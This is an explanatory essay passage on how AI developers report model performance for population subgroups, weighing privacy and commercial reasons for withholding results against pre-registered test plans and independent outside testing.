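Developers give two main reasons for withholding results, and each applies more to some details than to others. Privacy is a real concern when a slice is very small. If developers report that a model failed on both patients with a rare disease at a named hospital, colleagues or neighbours may be able to identify them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person. The noise distorts results most in small slices. An error of three cases changes the rate by half a percentage point in a slice of 600, but by ten points in a slice of 30.

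A simpler way to protect privacy is to merge very small groups or withhold their results, and to state in the report that the test included too few people from those groups to publish separate figures. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold results for a group of 600 people.

Privacy law can also stop a tester from recording who belongs to which group. The July 2026 changes to the EU AI Act reduced this obstacle. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a new Article 4a gives organisations a broader legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias.

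The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for training data and methods, which a competitor could copy. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may need to keep these private, but in that case ask for basic information about the groups in the training data. The argument is weaker for error rates, since knowing that a model misses 40% of lesions in one slice of the test data would not help anyone build a copy. Publishing them could still reduce the company's sales, but buyers have at least as strong an interest in knowing them. Publishing the test cases is harder to justify, because developers could then train on them.

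### Registration and outside testing

Clinical researchers limit selective reporting by registering a study before they see its results. A developer could do the same by filing a dated plan that lists the model version, the slices, the metric, the threshold and the pass mark. Readers could then compare the plan with the published report. If the plan in the skin example had listed skin type and camera together, a report on camera alone would have been obviously incomplete. The FDA's draft already asks companies to describe the performance criteria they set before a validation study.

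Registration does not ensure that a developer chooses the right slices. It also fails if the developer has already tried the model on the same data and registers only the tests the model will pass. The FDA draft addresses this by asking whether the test data are independent of the training data and kept away from the people who developed the model. Registration cannot cover failures that nobody predicted, such as those found by an automated search for slices. The developer should still report them, labelled as unplanned findings, and check them on new data.

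Outside testing leaves fewer of these choices to the developer, which can change the results greatly. The first Epic sepsis model scored well below the company's own figures when the University of Michigan tested it. But a tester who is paid by the developer and needs its permission to publish may produce an excellent report that only the developer reads. An outside tester also needs access to the exact version in use and the freedom to choose the cases. Even a thorough public test is less useful if the threshold in use is secret, as it was for the British police's face recognition program.
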